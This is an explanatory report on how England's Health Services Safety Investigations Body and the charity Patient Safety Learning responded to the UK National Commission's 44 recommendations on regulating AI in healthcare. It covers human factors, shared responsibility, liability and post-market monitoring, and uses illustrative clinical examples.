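# How patient safety bodies responded to the UK commission on healthcare AI

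## The Commission's report and the two bodies that responded

The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare (the Commission) is an expert panel that advises the UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) on rules for artificial intelligence in medical care. It published 44 recommendations on 10 September 2026. The Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB), which investigates patient safety risks in England, responded with a statement the same day. Clive Flashman of the charity Patient Safety Learning followed with an assessment on 23 September.

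Hospitals already routinely use AI to detect strokes and skin cancers early, and clinicians increasingly use ambient voice technology, software that listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note or letter. Robinson (2026), in *MHRA Sets Out 44 AI Recommendations for UK Healthcare*, described a deal under which the supplier Heidi will provide its ambient voice software to 1,239 GP practices in the Midlands and to more than 70,000 clinicians in 15 hospital and community trusts.

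### Origins and leadership

The MHRA, an executive agency of the Department of Health and Social Care, regulates medicines and medical devices in the UK to make sure they work and are acceptably safe. It regulates software only if the software counts as a medical device, which can include some products of a given type and exclude others. According to HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*, recent MHRA guidance treats some ambient voice products as medical devices, but not those that only transcribe, summarise, draft letters or suggest clinical codes for a clinician to review.

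The MHRA launched the Commission on 26 September 2025. The government had promised in its 10 Year Health Plan for England and its Life Sciences Sector Plan to make the NHS the most AI-enabled healthcare system in the world, and had committed to a new regulatory framework for medical devices as part of that effort. The existing framework also suited AI poorly. Lawrence Tallon, the MHRA's chief executive, told a parliamentary inquiry in June 2026 that the agency's approach to regulation assumes a very long development time, because medicines take many years to reach the market, while AI develops much faster. Tallon had already promised in the MHRA's launch press release, *New Commission to help accelerate NHS use of AI*, that the agency would act on whatever the Commission recommended.

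Two practising NHS doctors led the Commission. Alastair Denniston, the chair, is a consultant ophthalmologist in Birmingham and a professor of regulatory science, the study of how to assess and regulate new medical products. His deputy, Henrietta Hughes, is a GP and the Patient Safety Commissioner for England. The Commission therefore had a patient safety specialist in its leadership before HSSIB and Patient Safety Learning commented on its report. Her office is separate from both bodies.

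The MHRA's membership page, *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare*, lists twelve people, including the chair and deputy. They include Jennifer Dixon, chief executive of the Health Foundation think tank; Neil Lawrence, a machine learning professor at Cambridge; the legal scholar Richard Susskind; and the heads of two international bodies concerned with responsible AI in health. Four working groups gave the Commission advice from government departments, the health system, technology specialists and the devolved authorities of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland.

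The Commission was "non-statutory", meaning that it had no basis in legislation, and it could neither make rules nor oblige anyone to follow its recommendations. The MHRA described it as independent, but the agency hosted the Commission and supplied its secretariat, and Tallon chaired the working group of government departments. These close ties are relevant to the Commission's recommendation of stronger powers for the MHRA.

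### The evidence the Commission gathered

The Commission met monthly from October 2025 and heard, by the MHRA's count, from more than 12,000 people over the year. Most of that evidence came from surveys and other engagement. In the MHRA's *Shaping the future of healthcare* (2026), Hughes mentioned roundtables with over 30 organisations and 117 clinicians and sector representatives. The polling company Ipsos ran nationally representative surveys. In spring 2026, Ipsos and the Health Foundation also ran workshops in Cardiff, York and Milton Keynes, where 78 members of the public worked through the questions in depth. According to *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026), the MHRA's press release on the final report, workshop participants put accuracy first and regarded human oversight as a critical condition for using AI at all. They also wanted regulation to be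 proportionate to risk, and no group of patients to receive worse care because of AI.

Alongside this, the MHRA (2025) ran a public call for evidence from 18 December 2025 to 2 February 2026, which drew 761 responses. About two thirds came from individuals, mostly patients, members of the public or healthcare professionals, and the rest from organisations. Respondents chose to take part, so the percentages describe people interested in the subject and cannot be generalised to the population.

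The best-known result is that 73% of respondents disagreed or strongly disagreed that the current framework is sufficient for safety and performance standards specifically. The share who found it insufficient was lower for other parts of the framework: 71% for transparency, 65% for post-market surveillance (monitoring a device's safety and performance once it is in use), and 61% each for data governance and for the clinical evidence that manufacturers must supply.

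Respondents were dissatisfied for opposing reasons. In the MHRA's (2026) breakdown of responses by group, 81% of patients and members of the public found the framework insufficient on safety and performance standards, against 58% in the least critical group. Asked about the framework's effect on innovation, 77% of patients and the public called it somewhat or too loose, while 65% of industry respondents called it somewhat or too restrictive. Healthcare professionals leaned towards "loose" (52% to 37%), and healthcare providers, the organisations that employ them, leaned towards "restrictive" (48% to 38%). A respondent who called the rules insufficient could therefore have meant that they let unsafe products through, or that they were clumsy and kept good ones out. The 73% figure is good evidence that respondents wanted change, but much weaker evidence that they wanted tighter rules.

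Groups also differed on how much change they wanted. In most groups, a majority (54% to 59%) favoured "significant reform" rather than a "complete overhaul", but patients and the public were split almost evenly between the two (34% to 35%).

Respondents were also unhappy with the law on liability, which decides who must answer for harm. Three quarters of patients and the public considered existing law unfit for AI. Most industry respondents (62%) thought it works in most cases but leaves some scenarios uncertain. Respondents disagreed about who should be liable. Some chose the clinician who makes the final decision, some the hospital that deploys the tool, and others the manufacturer. The groups all wanted greater clarity, and many respondents favoured dividing liability according to each party's role.

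### What the report recommends

In the foreword to the MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026), Denniston and Hughes wrote that the people they heard from were debating how the health service should use AI, not whether it should. The Commission's central conclusion was that regulation needs to become more proportionate, follow products through their whole life and involve the whole health system. The MHRA had given the Commission a remit that went beyond medical devices and included accountability, clinical practice and the governance of healthcare organisations. Many of the recommendations therefore depend on government departments, NHS organisations and the devolved authorities as well as the MHRA.

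The first of the report's three chapters is about lifecycle regulation, which follows a product from design through use and updates instead of assessing it only once, for approval. The Commission reasoned that current methods suit products that change little, because one assessment before sale can cover most of what a regulator needs to know. An AI product may change quickly, and its performance may depend on the data, staff and working habits of the hospital that uses it. Developers also need to update their models to keep them working well, which is awkward under the current framework. The Commission therefore wants the MHRA to provide ways of planning and authorising changes in advance. It also wants a record of which version of a device is in use, and monitoring proportionate to the device's risks, benefits and uncertainties. It found that many manufacturers declare their own software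 to be Class I, the lowest-risk category of medical device, and register it without outside assessment. Some of those products may need more scrutiny before use. The chapter also covers staged authorisation, under which a new tool would first be used under close supervision, and enforcement, including fines for manufacturers that break the rules.

Haris Shuaib, chief executive of Newton's Tree, offered some support for this reasoning. His company monitors AI systems in use in the NHS, and he said in the MHRA's press release that performance can change once a system is in routine use. He has a commercial interest in monitoring and gave no figures, but his observation matches what respondents to the call for evidence said about performance drift.

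Chapter two covers system-wide responsibility and safe management, including the role of everyone who handles a product after the manufacturer has sold it. The Commission proposed a model of shared responsibility in which manufacturers, healthcare providers, professionals and regulators each have distinct duties. Contracts between a manufacturer and a hospital should state which risk controls each side has agreed to maintain. Otherwise, in the Commission's view, frontline staff may carry most of the burden once a tool is in use, without the support they need. Healthcare providers would receive "AI readiness" tools to judge whether they are fit to deploy a given product, and access to a shared collection of emerging practice. ai@cam (2026), the University of Cambridge's AI programme, explained the chapter's reasoning by saying that it is necessary to ask whether a model is safe, but that a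 hospital must also ask whether its own staff are using the system safely in that place and for that purpose.

The Commission also asked the Department of Health and Social Care to bring healthcare organisations together so that patients have access to redress when AI-assisted care falls below a reasonable standard. That recommendation does not settle who should be liable, a question on which respondents to the call for evidence had shown little agreement. Jennifer Dixon, who sat on the Commission and whose foundation was its research partner, said on the day of publication that the real test would be whether the NHS has the capacity, skills and systems to implement and monitor AI safely at the scale now needed. Many of the duties in this chapter would fall on hospitals, and they would not protect patients if hospitals lacked the staff to perform them.

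The last chapter, "Trust, transparency and predictability", starts from what the Commission heard most consistently from patients, which is that they want to know when AI plays a part in their care. The Commission recommended that healthcare organisations agree on a common approach to telling them, in proportion to what the AI does, so that a hospital need not issue a separate notice for every minor piece of software. It also proposed letting the public look up safety information about particular devices. It called for devices to be designed around the needs of the staff who use them, and for staff to have clearer information about how each product works. "Predictability" is mostly for developers, who would be able to approach regulators early and learn what evidence they will need. The Commission regards this as a way of supporting innovation.

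### The government's response

On 6 October 2026, less than four weeks after the report was published, the government accepted all 44 recommendations. According to its official page, the MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations* (2026) is a 42-page document that sets out first priorities for delivery and initial next steps for every recommendation. The government plans to implement them across the UK.

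Patient Safety Learning's *UK Government backs recommendations of NHS doctors-led AI Commission* (2026) relays the timetable from the MHRA's announcement:

| When | What the government or the MHRA promised |
|---|---|
| 6 October 2026 | Applications open for the third phase of AI Airlock, the MHRA's programme for testing AI devices and ways of regulating them under supervision |
| By December 2026 | Draft guidance on managing changes to AI-enabled devices as they adapt and improve |
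| During 2027 | A consultation on which AI products count as medical devices and how to classify them |
| By spring 2027 | A full roadmap with timelines and responsibilities for all 44 recommendations |

The draft guidance is the first item anyone can check. On 28 October, Healthcare Today's *Government accepts doctor-led AI use in healthcare recommendations in full* (2026) still gave December as the target. By 5 December 2026 there was no sign that the MHRA had published the draft, but it had most of the month left to do so.

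The government's acceptance "in full" covers commitments of different strength. The MHRA has set a date for the guidance on changes to devices. The government promised to explore new pathways for staged authorisation, which leaves several outcomes possible. For most of the 44 recommendations, the dates and responsible organisations will not be known until the roadmap is published. Hughes and Denniston both welcomed the government's response to their own report. Robinson (2026), in *UK Government Backs Plan for Healthcare AI Regulation*, quoted Hughes as particularly welcoming the commitments to monitor AI in use, involve patients more in decisions and provide clear routes to redress. Denniston told Healthcare Today that he was "delighted" and that the government had listened.

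### Reporting schemes and the two respondents

Much of what the Commission wants to know about AI in use depends on people reporting problems. One of the two existing schemes relevant to this is the MHRA's Yellow Card scheme, which lets staff, patients and others report problems with medicines and medical devices. The agency uses the reports to look for signs that a product is unsafe. The scheme already covers AI-enabled devices, although the call for evidence suggested that some healthcare professionals do not know this.

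Learn from Patient Safety Events (LFPSE) is the NHS service in England for recording patient safety incidents. Staff use it to report problems in care, such as a fall on a ward or a delayed diagnosis, whether or not a product was at fault. It is meant to help the health service learn from these incidents, while the Yellow Card scheme informs the product's regulator.

HSSIB becomes involved later, when someone needs to find out why care went wrong. It is a public body with legal powers to investigate, which it uses to learn from safety risks, not to assign blame. HSSIB's *Our response to the National Commission's recommendations on safe adoption of AI* (2026) is a short statement in the name of its interim chief executive, Rosie Benneyworth, so it carries the organisation's authority. HSSIB was also already working on the subject, having recently begun an investigation of ambient voice technology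 in hospitals.

Patient Safety Learning, a charity that campaigns for safer care, has no such powers. It cannot require a hospital to hand over records or a manufacturer to explain a fault, and it relies on persuasion and its contributors' knowledge. It runs the hub, an online library and forum where people share material on patient safety. Flashman's assessment appeared there under his own name, while the charity's separate paper on the regulation of AI in healthcare appears under the charity's name. His piece is therefore best read as the judgement of a person within the charity, rather than a formal position like Benneyworth's statement for HSSIB.

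The MHRA's published list of organisations that answered the call for evidence includes Patient Safety Learning but not HSSIB. HSSIB may still have contributed, because the MHRA asked organisations whether it could name them and the Commission also took evidence in several other ways. Both respondents wrote before 6 October, when the 44 recommendations were still proposals and the government had given no timetable for any of them.

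## HSSIB's response: support for shared responsibility and human factors

Rosie Benneyworth's statement for HSSIB welcomed the Commission's report, named no gaps in it, and asked for no new powers or duties for HSSIB or anyone else. The statement is under 400 words long and came out on the same day as the report, so it is better read as a first reaction than as a review of all 44 recommendations.

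### What Benneyworth supported

Benneyworth wrote that AI could improve patients' experience of care and help services cope with rising demand, provided patient safety stays central whenever the health service introduces a new technology. She took the Commission's phrase "safe, fast and trusted" to mean balancing innovation with patient safety, public confidence and oversight. ai@cam's *Reflections on the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026) puts less emphasis on balance and argues that much of the innovation people hope for cannot happen without trustworthy institutions to regulate and evaluate AI. Benneyworth similarly described clear information as a way to build confidence.

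Benneyworth thought that both patients and healthcare professionals should be told how the health service is using AI and how it will ensure safety. A patient told that software drafted a clinic letter, for example, would also need to know who checks the letter before it goes out. The Commission's transparency proposals cover both use and safety. Benneyworth added that patients and staff need easy routes to raise concerns, which she saw as a way for them to influence how organisations govern AI.

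She called lifecycle regulation and shared responsibility, two of the Commission's themes, "particularly important". She argued that no organisation can manage the safety of AI alone, so developers, healthcare providers, regulators, policymakers and professionals have to work together to find and deal with risks. She also approved of the Commission's wish for clear lines of accountability, meaningful oversight and a commitment to learning in this work.

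She expressed caution only about ambient voice technology, which HSSIB is investigating in hospitals. She described it as an example of AI that is spreading quickly with "patient safety implications not fully understood", but did not present this as a fault in the Commission's work.

Benneyworth did not mention staged authorisation, fines for manufacturers, redress or legal liability. The statement was too short to cover most of the 44 recommendations, so these omissions do not show what HSSIB thinks of the measures left out.

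### The human factors recommendation

The recommendation Benneyworth welcomed most warmly was about human factors, the study of how people, tools, tasks and surroundings interact. Specialists use it to design systems in which errors are less likely or do less harm. According to HSSIB, the recommendation says the MHRA should give manufacturers guidance on building human factors into the development, design and testing of software and AI-enabled devices.

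During development, a manufacturer would need to find out who will use the product and in what conditions. A tool that suits specialists at a quiet workstation may confuse a junior doctor using it between emergencies. Design includes how a result is worded, whether the screen shows how uncertain it is, and how easily the user can overrule it. As well as measuring how often the software is right, the manufacturer would need to test it with representative users under realistic pressure, and include some wrong outputs to see whether they notice.

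The MHRA had already intended to produce at least part of what the Commission was asking for. Taylor Wessing's *The current position of the MHRA on regulating software and AI*, a law firm's overview, describes MHRA plans for guidance on human-centred design, which would draw on evidence about usability, ergonomics and behaviour. The guidance was meant to prevent "systematic misinterpretation of software outputs". An error is systematic if, for example, many doctors misread the same screen in the same way. The manufacturer can fix the cause of such an error by changing the screen, whereas a single doctor's misreading may just be a slip.

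Manufacturers of medical devices already have a related duty to plan for foreseeable misuse of their products and document how they will manage the risk, as the law firm Bristows explains in *New MHRA guidance on regulation of ambient voice technology AI scribes*. A manufacturer can easily foresee that a tired clinician might accept a wrong answer without checking it. Guidance on human factors could make clear how much the MHRA expects manufacturers to do about that risk.

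Bristows also points out that the MHRA may state its expectations for all ambient voice products but has no jurisdiction over those that do not count as medical devices. Developers of those products may have no regulatory obligation to manage risk at all. The recommendation that Benneyworth welcomed most warmly may therefore have no force over some ambient voice products, the area where she was most cautious. Hospitals could partly address this by refusing to buy products without evidence of human factors testing. The MHRA could also change which AI products count as devices after its promised 2027 consultation on the question.

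### How an accurate tool can lead to harm

Suppose a hospital uses software to look for bleeding on brain scans. A patient arrives at three in the morning with signs of a stroke. A clot-dissolving drug may help if the cause is a clot, but could kill the patient if the cause is bleeding in the brain. The software displays "no bleed detected". The doctor, who has several other patients waiting, glances at the scan, sees nothing to contradict the message and gives the drug. The patient has a small bleed of a kind the software sometimes misses.

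The software in this example did not malfunction. Its manufacturer may have reported its accuracy honestly, and the hospital may have chosen it because it outperformed doctors working alone. Harm can still follow, as some invented but plausible figures show. Of every 100 patients with a bleed, the software finds 95, and a doctor reading the scans without help finds 90. If the doctor reads every scan independently, and the two make unrelated mistakes, the doctor will catch nine in ten of the software's misses, so both will miss only about one bleed in 200. If the doctor trusts every all-clear, they will miss all five of the bleeds in 100 that the software misses, ten times as many.

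Five misses are fewer than the ten the doctor would have made alone, so patients as a group are better off with the software. But four or five of every 100 patients with a bleed are harmed by a mistake the doctor would have avoided without the software. A hospital that counted on the doctor as a second check would also have badly underestimated the number of misses. In practice the difference would probably be smaller than tenfold, because faint bleeds are hard for both software and doctors to see, so independent checking would catch less than the calculation assumes.

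The MHRA has reached a similar view of human checking. Its *AI Airlock Phase 2 Programme Report* found that adequate human oversight may look different at different points in a device's life, and that treating it as a "fixed" safety control may be inadequate. A doctor who checks carefully in the first month may check less after a year in which the software has nearly always been right. The MHRA also found that controlled testing alone does not sufficiently reproduce real-world performance. It concluded that manufacturers should design pre-market studies with realistic conditions in mind and plan from the outset how to monitor the product once it is on sale. Both findings support the human factors recommendation, although a hospital would still have to measure how often its own staff accept wrong outputs.

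Manufacturers have raised the same problem. ABHI, the trade association for the UK's health technology industry, told the MHRA in its answer to the call for evidence that regulators have traditionally looked for tangible failures in devices. Software that supplies information causes harm less directly, through misleading outputs, users' excessive trust, bias or a gradual decline in performance. ABHI said regulators need to monitor performance in use because they cannot rely on finding a "smoking gun". It took this position even though its members would have to do much of the monitoring. In the brain scan example, an inspector would find no broken part, and a reviewer who looked only at the patient's notes might record that a doctor had misread the scan.

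How much a clinician can realistically check also depends on the software's role. The research project Shared CAIRE compared several arrangements to find which help clinicians and which risk adding to their stress and workload. In one, the software brings information to the clinician's attention, and in another it makes a recommendation. In the most hands-off arrangement, the software deals directly with patients outside the consultation room, and a clinician is expected to approve or veto its decisions later. That clinician has not met the patient for this decision and sees mainly what the software has passed on. The approval is meant as a safeguard, but it may rely on the same information that caused the software's error.

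### What healthcare providers would have to do

Under the Commission's model of shared responsibility, a healthcare provider's duties would start before anyone uses the product. The Department of Health and Social Care and the health departments of the devolved governments would provide the AI readiness tools, which HTN describes as tailored to introducing specific products and continuing to use them. A hospital could therefore be ready for a dictation tool but not for software that analyses brain scans.

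Besides assessing its own readiness, a provider would put risk controls in place and decide how to govern the product. In the brain scan example, it would need to find out who reads scans at night and whether those doctors know which bleeds the software tends to miss. It would also need someone to review missed bleeds, with the authority to suspend the software if there are too many. The Commission wants providers to treat this as part of ordinary good governance and clinical safety. In return for access to the shared collection of emerging practice, providers would contribute their own approaches and risk controls.

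The other main preparation is the contract that divides risk controls between the provider and the manufacturer. If the manufacturer's safety case depends on a radiologist reviewing every all-clear within an hour, the hospital should find this out before signing, and should not sign if it cannot provide the radiologist.

One weakness is that a provider would judge its own readiness. The Commission was wary of self-assessment by manufacturers, and hospitals have a similar conflict of interest, since one with a long waiting list and a promising product on offer may not want to find that it is unready. The Commission suggested a stricter test for staged authorisation, where a product does not yet have full approval. Hospitals taking part should be able to demonstrate sufficient readiness, which implies that someone else will look at the evidence.

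### Whether shared responsibility can leave accountability clear

Benneyworth supported both shared responsibility and clear accountability, which can conflict. If five groups share responsibility for a product's safety, each can blame the other four when something goes wrong. In *Aligning vision and reality*, Health Innovation Network, which helps the NHS adopt new technology, argued that poorly defined responsibility is a bigger risk than shared responsibility. It wanted clearly separated roles for manufacturers, NHS England, healthcare providers and clinicians.

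This is a convincing answer for any duty that someone can write down in advance. The missed bleed could have several causes, and for each of them it is possible to name the party that should have acted:

| What went wrong before the patient received the drug | Who could have prevented it |
|---|---|
| The message "no bleed detected" led doctors to believe that they need not look at the scan | The manufacturer, by testing the wording with users |
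| The manufacturer knew that the software missed small bleeds and did not tell the hospital | The manufacturer |
| The hospital gave the software to night staff without training them | The hospital |
| The doctor had the training, the time and a clear warning, and still did not look | The doctor |

More than one of these can be true of the same case, and then more than one party is accountable. Accountability is still clear as long as each party knew its duty beforehand. Benneyworth's position is therefore consistent, but it depends heavily on the details of contracts and local procedures that hospitals have yet to write.

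The position is harder to defend when everyone has done what they agreed to do. The software may miss a bleed within its published error rate, and a well-trained doctor may miss it too because it is very faint. The patient is harmed, but no one has broken a duty. The Commission's recommendation on redress may not help this patient, because it concerns people whose care "falls below what is reasonably expected". Careful doctors also miss things without AI, but AI could make such cases more common if more decisions depend on error rates that everyone has accepted in advance.

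### Clinicians' liability

Liability is narrower than accountability because it concerns who must pay compensation or face other legal consequences. The law firm Browne Jacobson noted in *AI in healthcare* that AI has no legal personality in England and Wales, so a court cannot hold the software liable. A person or an organisation has to answer for the harm, and the clinician who acted on the output is the easiest to identify.

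Doctors worry that they will become a "liability sink", taking the blame for failures that began elsewhere. In NHS care, the employer or a state-backed scheme normally pays compensation for negligence, so a doctor's main personal risks are complaints, disciplinary action and investigation by the professional regulator. Doctors in private practice also need their own cover against claims.

Patients' wishes could add to the problem. Healthcare Management's *'L-plate' style staged authorisations recommended for AI healthcare* quotes Henrietta Hughes, the Commission's deputy chair, as saying that patients want AI to support clinicians without replacing them, and want clear accountability. Keeping a clinician in charge of every decision satisfies the first wish. The second could lead to the same clinician being held accountable for every result, including those the clinician had no practical way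 to check. Some respondents to the call for evidence wanted whoever makes the final decision to be liable. That rule would treat a doctor who reads a scan with help from software the same as one who approves a long queue of decisions the software has already made.

According to Medical Protection, which advises and defends doctors, the Commission observed that professionals should not be accountable for risks they cannot realistically manage. The Commission proposes to share out duties more clearly through contracts, provider readiness and training. *Clarity on AI responsibilities in healthcare needed, National Commission says* (Bone, 2026) also reports its view that professionals need to know their responsibilities when they use AI. The summary for healthcare staff in the MHRA's *What the National Commission’s recommendations mean for you* (2026) says the recommendations could lead to clearer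 responsibilities and stronger training.

Sarah Townley, Medical Protection's deputy medical director, welcomed all this but was disappointed that the Commission made no specific recommendations on updating product liability law. Under the Consumer Protection Act 1987, a person injured by a defective product can claim from its producer without proving negligence. Parliament wrote the Act with physical goods in mind, and how far it covers software supplied on its own is uncertain. The Act also judges a product by what people were entitled to expect when the producer supplied it, a test that is hard to apply to software that is later updated. Townley argued that clearer law would protect doctors from being blamed for software errors and encourage developers to design safer products.

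Medical Protection's members gain if liability moves to manufacturers, but it reasonably wants responsibility to rest with whoever is best able to control or reduce the risk, and only the manufacturer can change how the software words an all-clear. The same principle would leave some liability with hospitals, which control staffing and training, and with doctors who ignore a warning they had time to read.

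The criticism is also fair given the Commission's own work. Quarterly Medical Law Review's *National Commission calls for evidence on the regulation of AI in healthcare* (2026) lists the management and distribution of legal liability as part of the Commission's scope. At their second meeting, in November 2025, the commissioners agreed that unclear liability was a significant obstacle to adopting AI in healthcare, according to the MHRA's *Summary minutes*. However, the MHRA regulates products and has no power to change the law of compensation, and the commissioners knew that legal bodies were already working on the question. Browne Jacobson, writing before the Commission's final report, noted that one of these bodies, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, was preparing a legal statement on liability for harms caused by AI. Such a statement can clarify the liability of doctors and hospitals under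 existing law. Only the courts or Parliament could move liability to manufacturers where existing law does not already place it.

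## Patient Safety Learning's response: Clive Flashman's assessment

Clive Flashman, Patient Safety Learning's chief digital officer, published his article on the hub thirteen days after the Commission's report came out. The opening summary of Flashman's *Reflections on the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare recommendations* (2026) lists three examples of the Commission's recommendations: staged authorisation, shifting evidence-gathering towards the period after a product goes on sale, and financial penalties for manufacturers. The summary doesn't indicate whether Flashman supports them.

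The three measures complement each other. If hospitals can use a tool before its manufacturer has gathered all the evidence, the manufacturer has to gather the rest later, when it already has customers and less reason to look for problems. Fines could give it a stronger incentive to look.

The charity had set out its position as an organisation more than seven months earlier. Patient Safety Learning (2026) summarised its answer to the MHRA's call for evidence on 5 February, three days after the call closed. Readers can use that answer to check which of the charity's requests the Commission took up, but not to judge what Flashman thought of the recommendations, because the charity wrote it before the Commission had made any.

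### What the charity asked for in February

The charity mainly complained that the current rules suit traditional medical devices, from surgical instruments to diagnostic scanners. It wanted a significant update based on a "systems approach", which treats safety as the result of how people, equipment and procedures work together. Patient safety would then shape how the NHS buys, designs and configures an AI product, as well as how the MHRA regulates it. Configuration is easy to overlook. For example, a hospital might set up an accurate tool to send urgent alerts to an inbox that no one reads at weekends, and accuracy tests would not reveal the problem.

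Much of the submission concerned products already in use. The charity recognised, as the Commission later did, that an AI system can work well at one site and fail in a more complex setting. It also warned that a system's capabilities, role and risks may change as it processes more data. Many medical AI products do not learn this way, and their models stay the same until the manufacturer releases a new version. For those products, the charity's suggestion that tools may need reassessment after a major upgrade or a change of model is more relevant. It thought that AI might have to be evaluated for much longer than other devices.

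It raised four points about how monitoring should work:

- Developers, regulators and healthcare providers need "sustained and transparent feedback loops".
- Continuous monitoring should be standard practice, with automated dashboards and audits that detect safety issues and start a regulatory review where necessary.
- Providers and manufacturers need effective ways to share information about incidents and risks, with support from regulators.
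- Patients' experiences should inform the monitoring.

The charity also wanted NHS England to consider oversight of AI in its ongoing review of two clinical safety standards, DCB0129 and DCB0160. The Commission could have recommended a change to the standards but had no power to make one.

### DCB0129 and DCB0160

Both standards deal with clinical risk in health IT systems in England. DCB0129 applies to the manufacturer, and DCB0160 to the healthcare organisation that deploys and uses the system. They cover health software whether or not it counts as a medical device, so they would normally apply to a letter-drafting tool outside the MHRA's jurisdiction.

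Each organisation has to appoint a clinical safety officer, a registered clinician with training in risk management, to oversee the work. It then looks for hazards, or ways the system could contribute to patient harm. For each hazard, it estimates how severe the harm could be and how likely it is, decides whether that risk is acceptable, and adds controls if it is not. It records the results in a hazard log and uses them to write a clinical safety case, which Patient Safety Learning describes as an argument, with supporting evidence, that a digital system is safe for use in healthcare. Once the system is live, both organisations have to keep collecting reports of problems and revise their analysis when the system changes.

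Suppose ambient voice software sometimes leaves a patient's penicillin allergy out of the letter to the GP. Under DCB0129, the manufacturer would log the hazard, its possible causes (background noise, or a model that treats the allergy as a minor detail) and its worst effect, the GP prescribing penicillin to that patient. It might then add a box where the clinician must confirm the patient's allergies before signing. In its safety case, the manufacturer should tell buyers that it is relying on this check.

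Under DCB0160, the hospital has to find out whether the check will work in its own clinics. Suppose, using invented figures, that the hospital sends 400,000 letters a year and the software omits an allergy from 200 of them. If doctors fill in the box while the patient is still in the room and catch nine omissions in ten, 20 faulty letters go out. If they sign the whole day's letters in a batch in the evening and catch only half, 100 go out. The software is the same in both cases, and the manufacturer may not know when doctors sign their letters. A hospital that only filed the manufacturer's safety case would miss the difference.

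The charity wanted more sandboxes, which are controlled environments where developers can test AI safely. It also wanted more test sites where developers can generate evidence with NHS data and working practices under MHRA oversight. Manufacturers and providers could then use the results in their safety cases. In the allergy example, a trial in several working clinics would measure how many omissions doctors catch, so the hospital would not have to rely on an estimate.

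The standards have two weaknesses for AI. Each organisation approves its own safety case, which creates the same conflict of interest as self-assessed readiness. The standards also suit software that behaves the same way until someone changes it, but the risk from an AI product can rise when no one has changed anything, for instance because a clinic begins to see more patients whose accents the software handles badly. A hospital has an obvious occasion to reopen its hazard log after an upgrade, but not during a slow decline, unless someone is measuring performance and has decided beforehand how bad a result should prompt action.

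### How the Commission's recommendations compare with the charity's requests

The ratings below are an editorial comparison, not the views of the charity or Flashman. They are based on published accounts of the recommendations, mainly HTN's. "Met" means that the Commission recommended what the charity had asked for. It does not imply that the charity persuaded the Commission, which received 760 other responses to its call for evidence.

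The Commission's proposals partly meet the criterion on feedback loops. The Commission wants processes for manufacturers to report declining performance and emerging risks, a better Yellow Card scheme, and clearer communication of safety concerns to patients and professionals. These changes would make it easier for information to pass from manufacturers and hospitals to the MHRA, and then to the public. HTN's account does not include a duty to tell a hospital what came of a fault it reported. Without that feedback, staff may conclude that no one reads their reports and stop making them.

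The commission's recommendations met Patient Safety Learning's request for continuous monitoring in principle. The Royal College of Radiologists' *RCR welcomes expert commission's blueprint for healthcare AI regulation* lists "continuous, real-world monitoring" throughout a device's life among them. The MHRA has since begun to act on this. According to the Health Research Authority's *Government response to AI in healthcare recommendations published* (2026), the third phase of AI Airlock will focus on post-market surveillance and on managing AI devices safely throughout their life. The charity had asked more specifically for automated systems that could trigger a regulatory review. HTN mentions "more regular performance reporting", which could mean anything from a live feed to an annual return.

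Automation would also be harder than it sounds. A dashboard can easily count the brain scans the software flags, but it cannot identify the wrong all-clears until someone rereads the scans or follows up the patients. A single hospital may also have too few cases to spot a problem quickly. Suppose a hospital sees 100 patients with a brain bleed each year, and the software goes from missing 5 of them to missing 10. The expected number of misses would rise from about 0.4 a month to 0.8, which no one could distinguish from bad luck. If 50 such hospitals pooled their results, the expected number would rise from about 21 a month to about 42, and the problem would be plain within weeks.

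The Commission partly met the charity's request for providers and manufacturers to share what they know about incidents, which the pooling in that example depends on. It recommended developing reporting and information sharing. Its collection of emerging practice would help less, because a hospital can describe a risk control without describing the incident that led to it. What a manufacturer must tell its customers about faults found elsewhere may depend on the contract each hospital signs.

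The charity wanted patients' experiences to inform post-market surveillance, and this has been partly met. Patients can already submit Yellow Card reports, and the MHRA expects the recommendations to strengthen the public's opportunities to raise concerns and have a say in how the health service uses AI. But for patients' reports to inform surveillance, someone has to analyse them alongside the technical data, because a patient may be the only person who knows that a letter is wrong.

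It is unclear whether the Commission addressed the clinical risk standards DCB0129 and DCB0160. According to the minutes of its second meeting, the commissioners discussed "clinical safety standards" among the health system's current sources of assurance. HTN's article names neither standard, but it condenses 44 recommendations, so their absence doesn't show that the Commission ignored them.

A provider that follows DCB0160 properly already does a good part of what it would have to do under the Commission's model of shared responsibility. If the Department of Health and Social Care builds its readiness tools on the existing safety case, hospitals will have one stronger process. If it designs them separately, a clinical safety officer may fill in two sets of forms about the same allergy box and have less time to find out whether doctors use it.

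The charity's other requests were broader:

| What the charity wanted | The nearest recommendation | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Shared responsibility over a product's whole life | Distinct duties for manufacturers, providers, professionals and regulators | Met |
| More sandboxes and test sites | Wider use of regulatory sandboxes | Met |
| Digital skills for staff, to prevent overreliance on AI | Stronger workforce capability across the health system | Met |
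| Ways to inform patients about the use of AI | A common approach to telling patients | Met |
| Training data that do not reproduce historic bias | Health equity as a critical aspect of safety and performance | Partly met |
| A single "front door" to the MHRA, NHS England and NICE, which advises the NHS on treatments and technologies | Predictable ways to approach regulators early | Partly met |
| An answer to who regulates AI that is not a medical device | An updated definition of a medical device | Partly met |
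| National leadership on liability | Work led by the Department of Health and Social Care on redress | Partly met |
| Guidance for people who use AI without a clinician | None in HTN's account | Unclear |
| More attention to cybersecurity | None in HTN's account | Unclear |

On inequality, the Commission was at least as ambitious as the charity. In their foreword to the report, which the MHRA published, Denniston and Henrietta Hughes asked readers to consider how every recommendation would affect everyone, not only the majority. The charity's request was narrower and easier to check. It wanted steps to ensure that the data used to develop AI models do not carry over historic bias, particularly against groups with protected characteristics. For a skin cancer tool, someone could check this by counting how many training images show dark skin. The guidance that follows will determine whether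 the Commission's principle leads to such checks.

The charity called the regulation of AI outside the definition of a medical device an unresolved issue, and the Commission's answer resolves only part of it. An updated definition would bring some products under the MHRA and clarify the position of others, but some software that affects patients will still fall outside the definition, wherever the MHRA sets its limits. DCB0129 and DCB0160 may be the main formal safety requirements that still apply to that software, so the charity's request about these standards may matter most for those products.

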